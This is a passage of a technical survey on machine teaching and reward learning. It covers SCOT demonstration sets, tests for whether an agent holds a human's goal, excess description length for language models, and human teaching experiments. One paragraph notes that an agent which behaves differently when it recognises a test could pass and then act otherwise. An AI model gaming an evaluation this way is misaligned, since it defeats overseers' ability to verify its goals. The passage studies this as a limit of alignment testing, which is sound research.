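So the number SCOT returns is an upper bound on the minimum, although the paper presents it as a lower bound on the queries an agent needs. To get a real lower bound, a designer can divide SCOT's number by the factor above or use optimisation software to solve the set-cover problem exactly. As with labelled cases, the designer can also find several conditions such that no demonstration covers two of them. The minimum is then at least the number of those conditions.

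Even the exact minimum is needed only to be certain of the right behaviour. A learner can do well with less if its guesses happen to be good, and the learner that saw random steps got 90% of its actions right. A learner can also do well with less if it is built to assume that the teacher chose the demonstrations carefully, as Brown and Niekum's is. For each candidate reward function, their learner runs SCOT to find what a good teacher would have shown, and it gives less weight to reward functions under which the actual demonstrations would have been an odd choice. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner.

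### A yardstick for questions and for benchmarks

SCOT's sequence of demonstrations is still a useful standard for judging agents that choose their own queries. Brown and Niekum tested three ways of choosing queries on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with ten features. For each query, the agent named a cell and received a 20-step demonstration starting there.

One strategy chose the cell where the agent was least sure which action to take. As the number of queries grew, it did no better than choosing at random. The second chose the query likely to change the agent's beliefs most, and the third chose the cell where the agent's current best guess risked the largest loss. Both did better than the first in later queries, and the third came close to SCOT. This suggests that better questions would improve little on the third strategy in grids like these, though a better sequence than SCOT's might exist.

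The paper also proposes ranking common benchmarks for learning from demonstrations by how hard their tasks are to teach. No such ranking seems to have appeared since. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a comparison of two sets of environments. It extends SCOT to choose environments first and then feedback within them. The table shows the average number of environments this method used from each set.

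| Kind of feedback | Grid world | Grid with lava |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparisons of two routes | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Corrections to the agent's route | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 |

The lava task looks slightly harder to teach by demonstration, twice as hard by emergency stops, and no harder by corrections. Anyone ranking tasks by difficulty would therefore have to state which kind of feedback they assume. The ranking would also depend on which features the designer lists. In another of Brown and Niekum's experiments, SCOT needed more demonstrations as they added features to a 6-by-6 grid, so a long list of features can make a benchmark look hard to teach.

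Larian and colleagues also explain why the kinds of feedback differ. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one compares the teacher's actions with every alternative along the way, while a comparison gives only one condition. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrow them down most, because they can rank two bad routes against each other, which a teacher who demonstrates only good routes never does.

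Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave an agent with wrong weights that fail in another, as with the robot that never skids in training. In their experiments, choosing the environments carefully reduced the loss in ten unseen environments to zero in the grid world and close to zero in the lava task. Spreading the same number of queries evenly left a clear loss in both.

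### Testing for a goal instead of teaching it

Testing whether an agent already has the right goal differs from teaching it the goal, because the tester asks the agent for answers instead of supplying them. Brown and colleagues compare such a test, a short list of questions that can check any agent, to a driving test.

For labelled cases, teaching a goal and testing for it have the same minimum. The two parcels that teach "red" also test for it. If an agent accepts the red square large parcel and the red round small one, "red" is the only one of the six goals it can have. A tester can't save questions by choosing each one after hearing the last answer, because an agent with the right goal always gives the same answers. Any list of questions that confirms the goal is therefore a teaching set.

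In tasks with many steps, the number of demonstrations needed for teaching can differ from the number of questions needed for testing. In the six-cell grid, one demonstration teaches everything, but the test needs two questions because asking which of two routes the agent prefers checks only one condition. The tester has to ask whether the agent would rather finish than keep crossing white cells, and whether it prefers the detour to the short cut.

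Brown and colleagues generate such a test for a larger grid in which the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. The reward is +50 for the goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each water cell. Two preference questions are again enough. One checks whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white cells, and the other checks whether it prefers white cells to water. An agent that answers both correctly must behave well everywhere in the grid, provided it meets the assumptions below.

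The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can report. If the agent can report its reward weights, one question is enough. If it can report only the reward of a given cell, the tester needs at most as many questions as there are features, because the tester can then solve a set of linear equations for the weights.

If the tester can only watch what the agent does, no finite test gives certainty. An agent that takes a wrong action 1% of the time in some cell still has a 61% chance of choosing correctly there 50 times in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three approximate ways to choose the cells in which to ask for an action. Asking in every cell where the choice matters a lot produced long, repetitive tests. Asking along the routes that SCOT would demonstrate took fewer questions and almost never passed an agent with the wrong goal. Asking only in the cells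 that give the non-redundant conditions produced even shorter tests but passed more such agents.

### Six questions for a simulated driver

In all these tests, the tester knows the human's reward function exactly. People usually can't write theirs down, so Brown and colleagues also tried to build a test from a person's preferences. In a driving simulator, a program had the person choose the better of two trajectories, up to 100 times. It then removed duplicate questions, questions about trajectories of nearly equal value, and those made redundant by other questions.

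With a simulated person answering, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, in the best case with only six of the original 100 questions. But the program had to collect all 100 answers before it could select those six, so it used more human information than the six answers. Around 50 answers would have been nearly as good as 100, since accuracy improved little after that.

A small pilot with human answers reached 72% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence because the researchers answered the questions themselves, and 72% was the highest result across several settings for how large a difference in value to ignore. They also judged whether a reward function was acceptable by checking whether one trajectory it produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a reward function that looks fine on one drive may cause trouble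 in situations that did not arise on that drive.

### Why a test can stay the same size

A tester who can build new environments needs only two, however many states the task has. Brown and colleagues prove this with a pair of gambles. They rescale the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

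Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human, and the tester accepts any value within 0.05 of that. In one environment, the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state, and the agent should stay. In the other, it offers 65%, and the agent should gamble. If the agent does both, it must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The same two environments check every other state at the same time, with different odds in each. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, a tolerance of 0.05 guarantees that the agent's total return is within 1 of the best possible in any environment with the same states and rewards. The largest possible return is 10.

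Learning the rewards takes more environments, because the learner has to search for each value instead of checking one. Brown and colleagues cite a binary search algorithm by Amin and Singh. The number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of states plus the logarithm of the precision. Halving the tolerance adds a roughly constant number of environments to the search and none to the test.

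The two queries still require many choices, because each asks for the agent's entire policy. With 1,000 states, the agent makes 1,996 choices. The tester must also know what every state is worth to the human, so the test reduces the number of questions put to the agent but still requires someone to supply the human's goal in full.

The result also depends on the agent being *rational*, meaning that it always acts optimally for some fixed reward function. This lets the tester predict its behaviour elsewhere from a few answers. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass and then do anything. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do the same if it happens to break ties the right way, so the tester must also assume that the agent prefers some states to others.

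The shorter tests for a single grid also assume that the human and the agent have reward functions built from the same features. If the island agent also likes standing near trees, and neither preference question involves trees, it can pass the test and later go looking for trees. Brown and colleagues regard shared features as their biggest assumption. They reply that a neural network can learn the features, and that newer methods let a robot notice when its own features can't explain what a person tells it. Those methods help only with robots designed to use them, but the test was meant to check any agent.

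Without such assumptions, the problem is much harder. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that it is NP-hard to check whether an ordinary feed-forward neural network has a given alignment property on every possible input. For systems that can run any program, no algorithm can always decide this. The two-environment test avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent is rational.

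### Goals that aren't weighted sums

SCOT, its successor by Larian and colleagues, and the island test all treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Some other work drops this assumption. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, allows an agent's hidden goal to be a reward function, an order of preference or a set of rules. Without the weighted sum, there are no half-spaces to make the smallest set of demonstrations simple to find, and such work can only give limits on how much information is enough.

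*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) describes an agent that learns its goal by asking a person questions. The agent first explores its environment without any reward. It then selects the actions it has tried whose ratings it can predict least well, and asks the person whether each was good or bad. The person may make random mistakes. The number of questions grows roughly as *H* × *d*², where *H* is the number of steps in the task and *d* measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. Roughly, *d* reflects how long a series of questions can continue with no answer following from the earlier ones. It is finite for weighted sums and for many curved functions, such as polynomials of limited degree.

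This number doesn't depend on how close to perfect the agent's behaviour must be. This is because every action is either good or bad, and the paper assumes that the person answers correctly with a probability clearly above one half, say 80%. Once the agent has estimated the chance of a "good" answer accurately enough to know whether it is above or below one half, it knows the exact reward and doesn't need a more precise estimate.

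For a 20-step task with eight weighted features, *H* × *d*² is 1,280, though the omitted constants and logarithms could make the real limit much larger. That limit is enough for any reward function in the class, so it is an upper limit on what an agent needs, and a benchmark designer can't use it as a lower limit. Kong and Yang mention experiments by other researchers in which agents learned complex tasks from 100 to 1,000 answers over about a million steps.

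For testing, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe what a person wants as a large collection of separate requirements instead of a single reward function. Each requirement has its own cases and pass mark. A self-driving car might have to imitate human drivers well enough on ordinary roads and also stay below a certain collision rate in dangerous situations. Exceeding the first requirement can't make up for failing the second.

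The tester draws requirements at random that the system never trained on and compares its results on them with its results on the training requirements. The number of new requirements depends only on the accuracy and confidence the tester wants. To measure the average squared shortfall to within ε, with at most a probability δ of being further off, the simplest version needs

8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε cases for each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,506 requirements with ten cases each, plus as many cases again from the training requirements. A more elaborate version needs fewer cases when ε is small. The number stays the same whether the system is a small network or a huge one, and however many goals it might have.

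That makes the method far more general than two preference questions, but it also takes far more work and is less exact. An average squared shortfall of 0.1 could mean that the system fails one requirement in ten as badly as possible. People also have to write the thousands of requirements, and the guarantee covers only the collection the tester draws from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what someone wants, which is another form of the problem of choosing the goal class.

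## Measuring what a pretrained model still needs to be told

The calculations so far started from a goal class that someone had written down, often with a prior as well. Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, makes it assign much higher probability to some goals than to others. This prior is spread over billions of numbers, so a designer can't look up the probability of "accept red parcels". But the model assigns a probability to each label before receiving it, so the designer can give it labels and record the surprise of each one.

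### Adding up the surprises

Donoway and colleagues explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Both have the same cases, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so each label takes as many bits as its surprise. After each label, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. The next label usually takes fewer bits because the model now predicts better. This scheme is called *prequential coding*, short for "predictive sequential".

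The length of Alice's message is the sum of the model's losses, where the loss on a label is its surprise just before the model trains on it. Part of that sum has nothing to do with learning. Even the fully trained model can't predict every label, so Alice would still need some bits for each one. *Excess description length* subtracts them:

excess description length = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − *n* × (final test loss),

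where the final test loss is the trained model's average loss on new cases.

Suppose Alice sends four labels, with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 bits. Her message is 3.8 bits long. If the trained model loses 0.25 bits per label on new cases, encoding four labels with it would take 1.0 bit, so the excess description length is 2.8 bits.

For an ideal learner, this gives the same answer as the earlier calculations. The two parcels that identified "red" had surprises of 1 and 1.58 bits, and afterwards the agent could predict every label with certainty, so the excess is the full 2.58 bits. The subtraction also handles wrong answers. When a person got 10% of yes/no answers wrong, 38 answers carried about 38 bits of surprise. An agent that knows the goal still has an average surprise of 0.47 bits per answer, and subtracting this for all 38 answers leaves the 20 bits that concerned the goal.

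Only the first pass through the labels counts towards the message, because after it Bob has all the labels and can go through them again without being sent anything more. Extra passes can still raise the excess description length by lowering the test loss.

The figure depends on how the model learns. A slower training method might give losses of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 bits on the same four labels and, after more passes, reach the same test loss of 0.25. Its excess description length would be 4.6 bits, although the human supplied the same information. A model that learns nothing scores zero, as does a model that already knew everything. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training method and the performance the model reached.

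The measurement doesn't establish a minimum either. Alice's 3.8 bits were enough for Bob to rebuild the trained model, given the cases and the training method, but a well-chosen sentence might have needed fewer. If Alice also picked the cases to be helpful, her choice gave Bob information that the sum doesn't count. The 3.8 bits are still a better figure than the 2.8 for reporting how much information was *enough*. The measurement should be repeated, since the result varies with the sample of labels and their order.

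### Random labels, rare cases and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues illustrate what the measure counts with several simple cases, including one where the labels are random. If someone labels parcels A, B, C or D by rolling a four-sided die, each label takes 2 bits, and 100 labels take 200. The model may memorise all of them, but its loss on each new parcel is still 2 bits, so the excess is zero. In experiments with real models, the excess also fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the labels.

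So the measure counts only information that carries over to new cases. A person whose goal consists of 100 unrelated decisions has to supply 100 bits, as calculated earlier, but the measure would count none of those bits if the test used other cases.

Rare cases add little to the measured total, even when they are what the human cares about most. Suppose 1% of parcels are hazardous and the human wants the agent to set them aside. The model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first five hazardous parcels it sees and zero on later ones. Learning this rule therefore adds 5 bits over 1,000 labels for randomly chosen parcels. A model that never learned it would have an average test loss only 0.01 bits higher.

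The measure also can't show that a goal is still ambiguous, because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Suppose every red parcel at the depot happens to be large and every blue one small. An ideal learner that starts with six equally likely goals can't separate "red" from "large", but it still reaches a perfect test loss because both goals give every parcel the same label. Its excess description length is 1.58 bits, enough to narrow six goals to two. This figure doesn't include the additional bit needed to choose between those two. Measurements on CoinRun's original levels would have the same limitation, since "get the coin" and "go right" agree on all of them.

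Answer formats also distort the measurement. If every answer has to read "The answer is 12", the first few labels are unexpected mainly because of their wording. The model learns the wording quickly, and only later labels add much information about how to get to 12. In a task like the parcels, where identifying the goal takes 2.58 bits, a few unexpected words could easily add more bits than that. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the label that contains the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

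Finally, some tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are *K* of them, each example uses one at random, and the model saves Δ bits on an example once it has seen that piece before. The expected excess description length after *n* labels is about

*K*Δ(1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)e^(−*n*/*K*)).

With 100 pieces worth 1 bit each, ten labels give about 0.5 bits in total, 179 labels give 53, and the total approaches 100 with more labels. The first labels add little because a model that has seen ten pieces still fails on the other 90, so its test loss stays high. The bits per label rise to a peak of 0.3 at around 179 labels and then fall. A rise like this suggests that the model is learning something new. If it already has the ability, the bits per label should fall from the start.

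### When one label settles everything

A model may already be able to do a task and be unsure only about which of several rules to follow. Donoway and colleagues correctly argue that one label can then be enough, but the proposition they give for this doesn't work as stated.

The proposition concerns a learner with *m* equally likely rules and *k* possible labels. It assumes that only one rule predicts the label the learner sees, and that every possible label is predicted by the same number of rules, *m*/*k*. Together these conditions imply that *m*/*k* is 1, so there are as many labels as rules. The proposition concludes that the example adds log₂ *k* bits to the excess description length and removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty. This conclusion is worded as if the two amounts could differ, but the conditions make them equal.

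The paper's intended case is a yes/no label that settles a choice among many rules. If only one of 100 equally likely rules gives "yes" for a case, a "yes" carries 6.64 bits, much like the label on payment 37. All 6.64 bits count towards the excess description length, because the learner can now predict everything. The paper's more general limit, the smaller of log₂ *k* and log₂ *m*, would allow only 1 bit, so it underestimates how much a single label can add.

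But a yes/no label still gives at most one bit of information about the rule on average, so the paper is wrong to suggest that this average can exceed the label's average surprise.

One example can reliably supply many bits if a teacher who knows the goal picks the case, or if the label has many possible values. Such labels are common in language-model training, where a "label" is often a whole written solution and could carry hundreds of bits. The amount of information a model gets when it learns from a single example can therefore vary widely.

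### How little it takes to bring out an ability

Researchers have mainly used excess description length to distinguish two effects of *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples. *Elicitation* brings out an ability that the model already has, and *teaching* gives it a new one. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) compares the two on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. In many cases, a few bits in one example were enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance.

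An intervention by Donoway and colleagues supports this distinction. Their experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that depended on that skill changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The later task was the same, so the number of bits required depends on the model as well as the task.

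Other researchers have limited how much they change the model instead of counting the bits in its labels. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trains only a few randomly chosen parameters and measures how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of showing it solutions.

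*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) looks for the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. It stores text in a code based on the model's predictions, as Alice does. The table includes the paper's results for Olmo3-32B, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The sizes in the first two rows assume 16 bits per parameter.

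| Source | What the researchers added | Size in bits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* | 10 to 100 trained parameters | 160 to 1,600 | up to 50% of the gap closed |
| *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* | thousands to tens of thousands of trained parameters | 16,000 or more | 95% of the gap closed |
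| Morris and colleagues | 13 trained parameters | 208 | 91% on GSM8K |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | a short program | 4,358 | 72.2% on GSM8K |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | a longer program | about 1.2 million | 78.4% on GSM8K |

None of the pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved more than 29.6% of the problems without a program. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) therefore raised Olmo3-32B's score by more than 40 percentage points, and a program 275 times longer raised it by another six.

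These sizes are upper limits, because a shorter program or a smaller change might work as well. They also measure only the final program or change, not the search that produced it. Reinforcement learning ended with 208 bits of parameters, but someone also had to supply a way to check answers so that training could reward the correct ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program and leave out the data and trials they used to find it. The test for simulated drivers had the same problem, since its six questions came from 100 human answers.

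Morris and colleagues report that training on written solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. This is probably because a written solution contains many bits about wording, which the model learns along with how to solve the problem.

*Post-training*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, also changes how many bits the model needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 5 million bits to get their best GSM8K score from the pretrained Olmo3-7B. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training had included the GSM8K training data, which may explain part of the difference.

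A model can sometimes do without human labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a pretrained model labels some cases, uses its own labels as examples in its next prompt, and has to keep its answers logically consistent. This closed 83–100% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correct ones. Repeated fine-tuning with this method closed 91–99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on correct labels. These results held with about 2,000 cases but not with about 30,000, because fine-tuning on correct labels improved more than the unsupervised method did.

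So in the smaller experiments, most of what the correct labels seemed to add was already in the model. An evaluator who saw only the improvement after fine-tuning on human labels could easily have credited all of it to the humans.

### Bits about the ability and bits about the goal

Little of the information in these experiments needs to be about what the human wants. The goal in GSM8K is obvious, since anyone who poses a maths problem wants the right answer. The 4,358 bits probably get the model to work through the problem and answer in the expected form. The parcel examples, by contrast, only have to show whether colour or shape matters to the human, since any recent language model can already tell red from blue and square from round in a written description.

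Some bits concern neither, and are only about the answer to a single problem. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its answer by asking a stronger one ten yes/no questions. On eight benchmarks in maths, science and code, this closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models. The small model needs ten more bits for the next problem, whereas a goal has to be identified only once.

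Excess description length measures everything the model learned from the labels as one total, so it doesn't separate learning the goal from learning the ability or the format. Several older studies contain parts of an experiment that could separate them.

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared how many labelled examples models needed to reach the same accuracy when fine-tuned with and without a written description of the task. The description was often worth hundreds of examples. But Webson and Pavlick later tested models with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and their results suggested that the models weren't making good use of what the instructions meant.

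*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels on the examples in prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. The examples still showed the model what the cases looked like, which answers were possible and what format to use, and this was mostly enough for familiar tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Kim et al., 2022) replied that the effect of correct labels varies a lot with the set-up. So an improvement from examples doesn't prove that the model learned the goal from their labels.

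AmbiBench, from *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), removes these other clues. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The model has to label the sentence X or Y, and the format and possible labels are the same whichever feature matters.

If a learner considers only those two features, there are four possible goals, because X could mean the presence or absence of either feature. Identifying one takes 2 bits. The first labelled sentence leaves one goal for each feature. If the features vary independently, each further sentence has a one-half chance of distinguishing these two goals, so an ideal learner needs three random examples on average. After 20 examples, the chance that the goal is still ambiguous is about one in 500,000.

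Tamkin and colleagues compared models and people with such an ideal learner. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, identified the goal from examples more accurately than the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than the ideal learner. They also gave models and people two examples that fit both features, with or without an instruction naming the right one. Without the instruction, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except that people scored 100% on a task about whether the sentence contained "not". Their prior apparently favoured negation so strongly that they needed no information to choose it.

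The researchers then fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control model trained on similar prompts in which only one feature varied didn't improve. The first model had therefore improved because it learned to use examples to work out which feature mattered, not because it had practiced with the sentences and the format. This ability carried over to features it had not trained on.

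These models are long out of date, and the benchmark has only two candidate features per sentence. The design still works for newer models, though, and it makes prequential coding easy. Tamkin and colleagues gave each model all 20 examples in one prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each correct answer given the examples before it. The surprises can be computed from these probabilities and added up without training the model.

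In *Think Big, Teach Small*, Jaimovitch-López and colleagues (2021) used teaching sets to compare GPT models, program-writing systems and people. They gave each learner very small sets of examples of simple algorithms, then added more to see how many it needed. The sets belong to the same line of research as teaching size, in which the learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples. A set that identifies a goal for that learner may not identify it for a language model, because the model's prior can favor a different kind of simplicity. The number of extra examples the model needs roughly measures how far its prior differs from that learner's.

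An experiment could separate the two kinds of information by combining these ideas with teaching the skill first. It needs four conditions, and the table lists what the labels still have to supply in each.

| | Goal described in words | Goal withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Skill and format taught first** | almost nothing | the goal |
| **Skill and format not taught** | the skill and format | the goal, skill and format |

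A researcher could first train the model on many short runs of labelled parcels, picking one of the six goals at random for each run. This would teach the model the notation, the answer format and that one feature matters, without favouring any goal. The researcher would then show the model new parcels labelled for "red" and add up its surprise at the labels, once with the goal described and once without. The difference is the number of bits the description supplied. If the model assigns equal probability to all six goals, the difference should be 2.58 bits.

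Labels for a different goal would serve as a check. If a model that hasn't had the first round of training gets better at picking out red parcels after seeing parcels labelled for "square", it must have learned something about the notation or format, since those labels contain nothing about red. Only the additional improvement from labels for "red" can come from information about the goal.

A model without that first round would probably not treat the six goals equally. If the model already has the skill and format, and the labels for "red" supply 1 bit while those for "small" supply 5, then it started with a probability of about 1/2 for "red" and 1/32 for "small". Repeating this measurement for each goal would measure the part of the prior that nobody could write down. The result would apply only to that version of the model and that way of presenting the task, because another round of post-training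 could change it.

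## How close human teachers come to the minimum

A calculated minimum applies to a teacher who knows every alternative goal and picks the cases that best rule them out. In experiments, people who taught a robot or a program without being told how to teach rarely picked those cases.

### Teaching a robot what people can pick up

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first placed photographs of 31 objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then held up photographs one at a time and told the robot the label, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, so every participant got the same response.

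The goal is a cutoff on a line, as in the invoice example, so the two cards next to it are enough to identify it. Participants used about eight cards on average and at most 15.

| What participants did | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started with clear cases of both kinds and worked towards the cut | 14 | 45% |
| Worked along the line from one end | 14 | 45% |
| Showed only graspable objects | 3 | 10% |
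| Started with the two objects beside the cut | 0 | 0% |

The split between the first two rows is rough, because the researchers based it mostly on whether the first two cards had different labels. But the preference for clear cases is obvious. Twenty people began with the object they considered most graspable and six with the least graspable. Asked why they hadn't started near the cut, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

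The three people who showed only graspable objects never ruled out the possibility that everything is graspable. All three were in the group that could speak freely, and they told the robot why they thought the objects were graspable, so a count of cards leaves out some of the information they gave.

Teachers may start at the extremes because they assume, perhaps without realising it, that the robot also notices colour, weight and the many other ways in which a toothbrush and a building differ. Khan and colleagues model a learner that picks a feature and a cut at random from all those that fit the cards so far. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, the right cut is at 0.5 on graspability, and the other features are unrelated to the label.

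Suppose the teacher shows a graspable object at position *a* and a non-graspable one at *b*. The cuts on graspability that fit both cards cover a length of *a* − *b*. On each irrelevant feature, the two objects are 1/3 apart on average, and any cut between them also fits. If *c* is the total length of these irrelevant stretches, the learner's expected error is

((½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*) / (2(*a* − *b* + *c*)).

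With nine irrelevant features, *c* averages 3. If the teacher shows the two objects right beside the cut, *a* − *b* is almost zero, so the learner almost certainly picks an irrelevant feature and gets half of all new objects wrong. The best pair is at about 0.94 and 0.06, which reduces the error to 44%. Later cards quickly rule out the irrelevant features, so the best distance between the two objects falls from about 0.87 for the first pair to 0.65, 0.39 and then 0.21.

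This resembles what 14 of the participants did, but it doesn't explain what the other 17 did. It also assumes that the teacher wants the robot to do as well as possible after every card. If only the final result matters, the teacher has no reason to begin with clear cases.

If teachers do think this way, part of the gap between two cards and eight comes from the goal class. A teacher who thinks the robot might be sorting by weight or colour has more alternatives to rule out, and two cards may not be enough. Researchers who compare teachers with a calculated minimum should therefore tell them which alternatives the calculation includes.

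### What instructions change

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, had 160 people teach a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an "angry" face with brows raised at the outer ends and a mouth turned down. Each face had 8 or 16 features, and the goals had two, four or eight conditions. These goals are conjunctions, so the minimum is the number of conditions plus two.

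Half the participants received step-by-step instructions based on the best method. The other half received none, but the researchers promised extra pay to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples.

| | Guided (80 people) | Unguided (80 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the goal | 41 | 17 |
| Identified it with the minimum number of examples | 17 | 1 |
| Robot's accuracy after the minimum number | 82% | 39% |

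The robot answered only when all the remaining goals agreed, so these accuracies are the share of faces it could classify with certainty.

Unguided teachers often changed one feature at a time. That makes sense with a human pupil, who might lose track of several changes, but this robot could have learned from all the irrelevant changes at once. Guided teachers had most trouble with the rejected faces, each of which had to break exactly one condition. For each one, they had to restore the original face and remember which conditions they had already covered. Although 57 of them reported no problems, only 17 followed the instructions perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing.

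Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person show two accepted faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, and that the robot then ask about the remaining features one at a time. This division needs no more labelled faces than the minimum and leaves the tedious part to the robot.

Teachers also need to know what the learner can perceive. In another of their experiments, a program distinguished polar bears from other animals by the colours in photographs. The researchers advised some participants to show animals that were easy to confuse with polar bears, and these participants often chose a particular picture of a panda. A panda looks like a polar bear to a person, but this picture wasn't a close case for the program.

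Instructions had a similar effect on demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to choose starting points on a map, from which a program drew the best route. Half were advised to start where other routes were almost as good as the best one. Of these 40 people, 17 chose the best possible demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 who got no advice.

The advice seems to have helped some teachers a lot and others hardly at all. In one task, crossing dark terrain used ten times as much battery as crossing light terrain. The best demonstration ruled out all but 0.06% of the possible reward weights, by the volume method described earlier. Teachers without advice left 54% on average, and teachers with advice left 30%. Four of the ten advised teachers found the best demonstration, so the other six must have left about 50% on average.

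### Showing a task and doing it

Even without instructions, people behave differently when they know that someone will learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues gave 60 people a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions, or 3 bits. One group only had to reach a target, while the other also earned the points that another person would score after watching them.

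People in the second group took detours over several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops on them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group, but the two groups won about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred the rewards more accurately from the second group's routes than from the first group's.

In a second experiment, the grid had three possible targets, two of them one above the other on the right. Someone heading for the upper one could go right and then up, but the first few steps would look like a walk to the lower one. People showing the target chose the more revealing route in 61% of the trials where the choice mattered, compared with 35% for people only trying to reach it.

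Recordings of people doing their ordinary work may therefore contain less information about their goals than demonstrations they make for a learner. Benchmark designers should specify which of the two they use.

### Learners that expect a good teacher

As with the 100 payments, a learner can draw conclusions from what a helpful teacher chose not to show. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching takes the grass to show that it's allowed. A robot that starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement should be 67% sure that grass is forbidden if the person was just walking somewhere, and completely sure if the person was teaching.

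BIO-IRL, Brown and Niekum's learner for careful teachers, multiplies the usual probability of the demonstrations under each candidate reward function by e^(−λ × gap). The gap is how much less informative the demonstrations are than the ones SCOT would choose for that candidate. A larger λ puts more weight on the assumption that the teacher chose informative demonstrations, and when λ is zero, BIO-IRL is a standard learner.

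If the teacher in the six-cell grid demonstrates only the route from the bottom right, the route fits weights of −1 for white and either −2 or −3 for grey. To teach −3, a good teacher would have started from the top right, because that route gives both necessary conditions, while the bottom-right route gives only one. Teaching −2 also takes two conditions, but no single route gives both, so no other first route would have been better. The paper measures the gap between the demonstrated route and the best one using angles. A simpler measure, the difference in the share of necessary conditions each route gives, is 0.5 for −3 and zero for −2. With λ = 10, a learner that initially considered −2 and −3 equally likely now considers −2 about 150 times as likely as −3.

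If the teacher has −2 in mind, BIO-IRL needs one fewer demonstration than a standard learner, which would also need to see the route from the top right. But a careless teacher with −3 in mind might have started in the nearest corner. BIO-IRL would then infer the wrong goal with high confidence and take the short cut through the grey cell. In Brown and Niekum's ball-sorting test, SCOT chose all the demonstrations, so the good results there don't show how well BIO-IRL learns from careless teachers.

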